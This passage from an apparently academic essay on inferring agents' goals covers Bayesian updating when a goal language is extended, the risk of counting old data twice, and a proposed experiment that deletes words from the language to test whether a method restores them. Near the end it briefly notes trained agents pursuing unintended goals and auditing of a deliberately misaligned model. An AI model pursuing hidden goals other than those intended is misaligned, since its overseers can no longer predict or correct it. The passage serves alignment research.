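An abstraction adds no hypotheses, so under reverse Bayesianism no probabilities should change. But adding `safely` to V1 reversed the odds between "touch the coin" and "touch the coin without ever touching an enemy", even though nobody had observed the agent further or thought of a new goal.

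A shift in the prior is justified only if the corpus represents the agents under study, and researchers who assume this should say so. If they only want a faster search, they can keep the old prior.

Simply adding a new atom to the grammar also breaks the rule. With nine equally probable symbols instead of eight, the odds favoring a three-symbol goal over an eight-symbol goal rise from 8⁵ to 1 (about 33,000 to 1) to 9⁵ to 1 (about 59,000 to 1), even if neither goal uses the new symbol. To follow the rule, researchers can multiply every old goal's probability by 1 − p and divide p among the goals that use `at-wall`.

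### Counting the same data twice

The inspector's conclusion seems sensible, but the five positive tests that support the new hypothesis also prompted it. A hypothesis designed to fit the data will fit them whether or not it is true, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it would be for a prediction made in advance.

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, illustrate the danger of adding hypotheses made to fit data already seen. In their example, a process produces a 1 with probability 0.9 and a 0 otherwise. After ten outcomes, someone proposes a hypothesis that gives exactly those ten outcomes a probability of 1. A prior of 1 in 200 gives this hypothesis a posterior probability above 1 in 10, even if the true hypothesis is already on the list. They prove that an endless supply of such hypotheses can keep the predictions from ever settling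 on the right values, even when all the new hypotheses share a limited amount of prior probability.

Their solution is to neutralize the old data by treating the new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the existing hypotheses did on average. Its probability therefore starts at its prior, and only later observations can raise it. Wenmackers and Romeijn, by contrast, want old evidence to be able to confirm a new hypothesis, as it seems to do for the inspector.

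Description length is a partial compromise. Suppose researchers fix a code for writing atoms before they see any runs, and `at-wall` takes 40 bits in that code, as in the earlier example. Ten runs past a misplaced coin, at 5 bits each, turn the wall goal's 37-bit disadvantage into a 13-bit lead, even if those runs prompted the researchers to invent the atom. Counting those runs is reasonable because an atom that memorized them would take many more bits to write. If the atom is a neural network trained on the runs, its length has to include its weights.

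Often there is no such code, for instance when a language model suggests a word after watching the agent. Researchers should then at least count how many suggestions they tried, because choosing the best of 1,000 can produce an apparent advantage of about 10 bits by chance, as much as two of these runs provide.

It is safer to use some runs to invent the primitive and keep the others to test it. The philosophical disagreement matters little in practice when new data are easy to collect, but it matters more when the revealing behavior happened once and nobody can reproduce it. The inspector can dip a fresh strip in clean water, and a researcher can build another level with the coin in a new place.

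### Deleting a word on purpose

All of these tests would be easier to interpret if researchers knew the agent's goal. They could give agents known goals, delete the words needed to state those goals from the language, and measure how well a method recovers them. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues similarly suggest a set of synthetic problems built from a known library for library learning in general.

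For goal inference, the experiment could work as follows:

1. Write a few dozen goals in a rich language such as V2, and build agents that pursue them.
2. For some goals, delete only the abstractions that make them short. For others, delete the atoms, for example by reducing V2 to the touch record.
3. Give the method the agents' behavior and the reduced language, and let it invent new primitives.
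4. Compare its predictions with the agents' behavior in new levels, chosen so that the true goal and its likely rivals lead to different actions.
5. Repeat the inference with the full language, and with the reduced language but no invention, using the same computing budget each time.

The share of the lost accuracy that the method recovers is

(accuracy with invention − accuracy without) / (accuracy with the full language − accuracy without).

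If the full language predicts 90% of the agents' choices, the reduced language 50%, and the reduced language with invented primitives 80%, the method has recovered 75% of the accuracy lost to the deletion. Recovery would show that the method makes goals easier to find if step 2 deleted abstractions, or that it makes new goals expressible if step 2 deleted atoms. The experiment should also delete some words that the goals do not need, because a method that invents just as many primitives in those cases is not responding to a gap in the language.

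An agent trained on a known reward may not pursue the corresponding goal, as in CoinRun. The first round of experiments could therefore use planners, which pursue a stated goal by construction. Later rounds could use trained agents, once interventions have confirmed what they pursue.

Researchers should also check that the deletion makes the goal impossible to express, since other words may still combine to express it. To do this, they should find two trajectories that score differently under the goal but cannot be distinguished in the reduced language. If a language model proposes the new primitives, it still has the word "wall" after researchers delete it from V2. Some of the goals should therefore be ones without a familiar name, such as standing in a column with an even number of filled cells.

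Some studies with planted objectives contain parts of this design. Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models with known aims, but they specified in advance whose preferences it would compare. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' automated investigators had to diagnose a deliberately misaligned model, but they could describe the problem in ordinary English. *RevengeBench* also has known answers, but they are policies rather than objectives, and its programming languages can already express all of them. A deleted-word experiment could start from any of these studies, but it would have to restrict the vocabulary and then measure whether the method restores what is missing.
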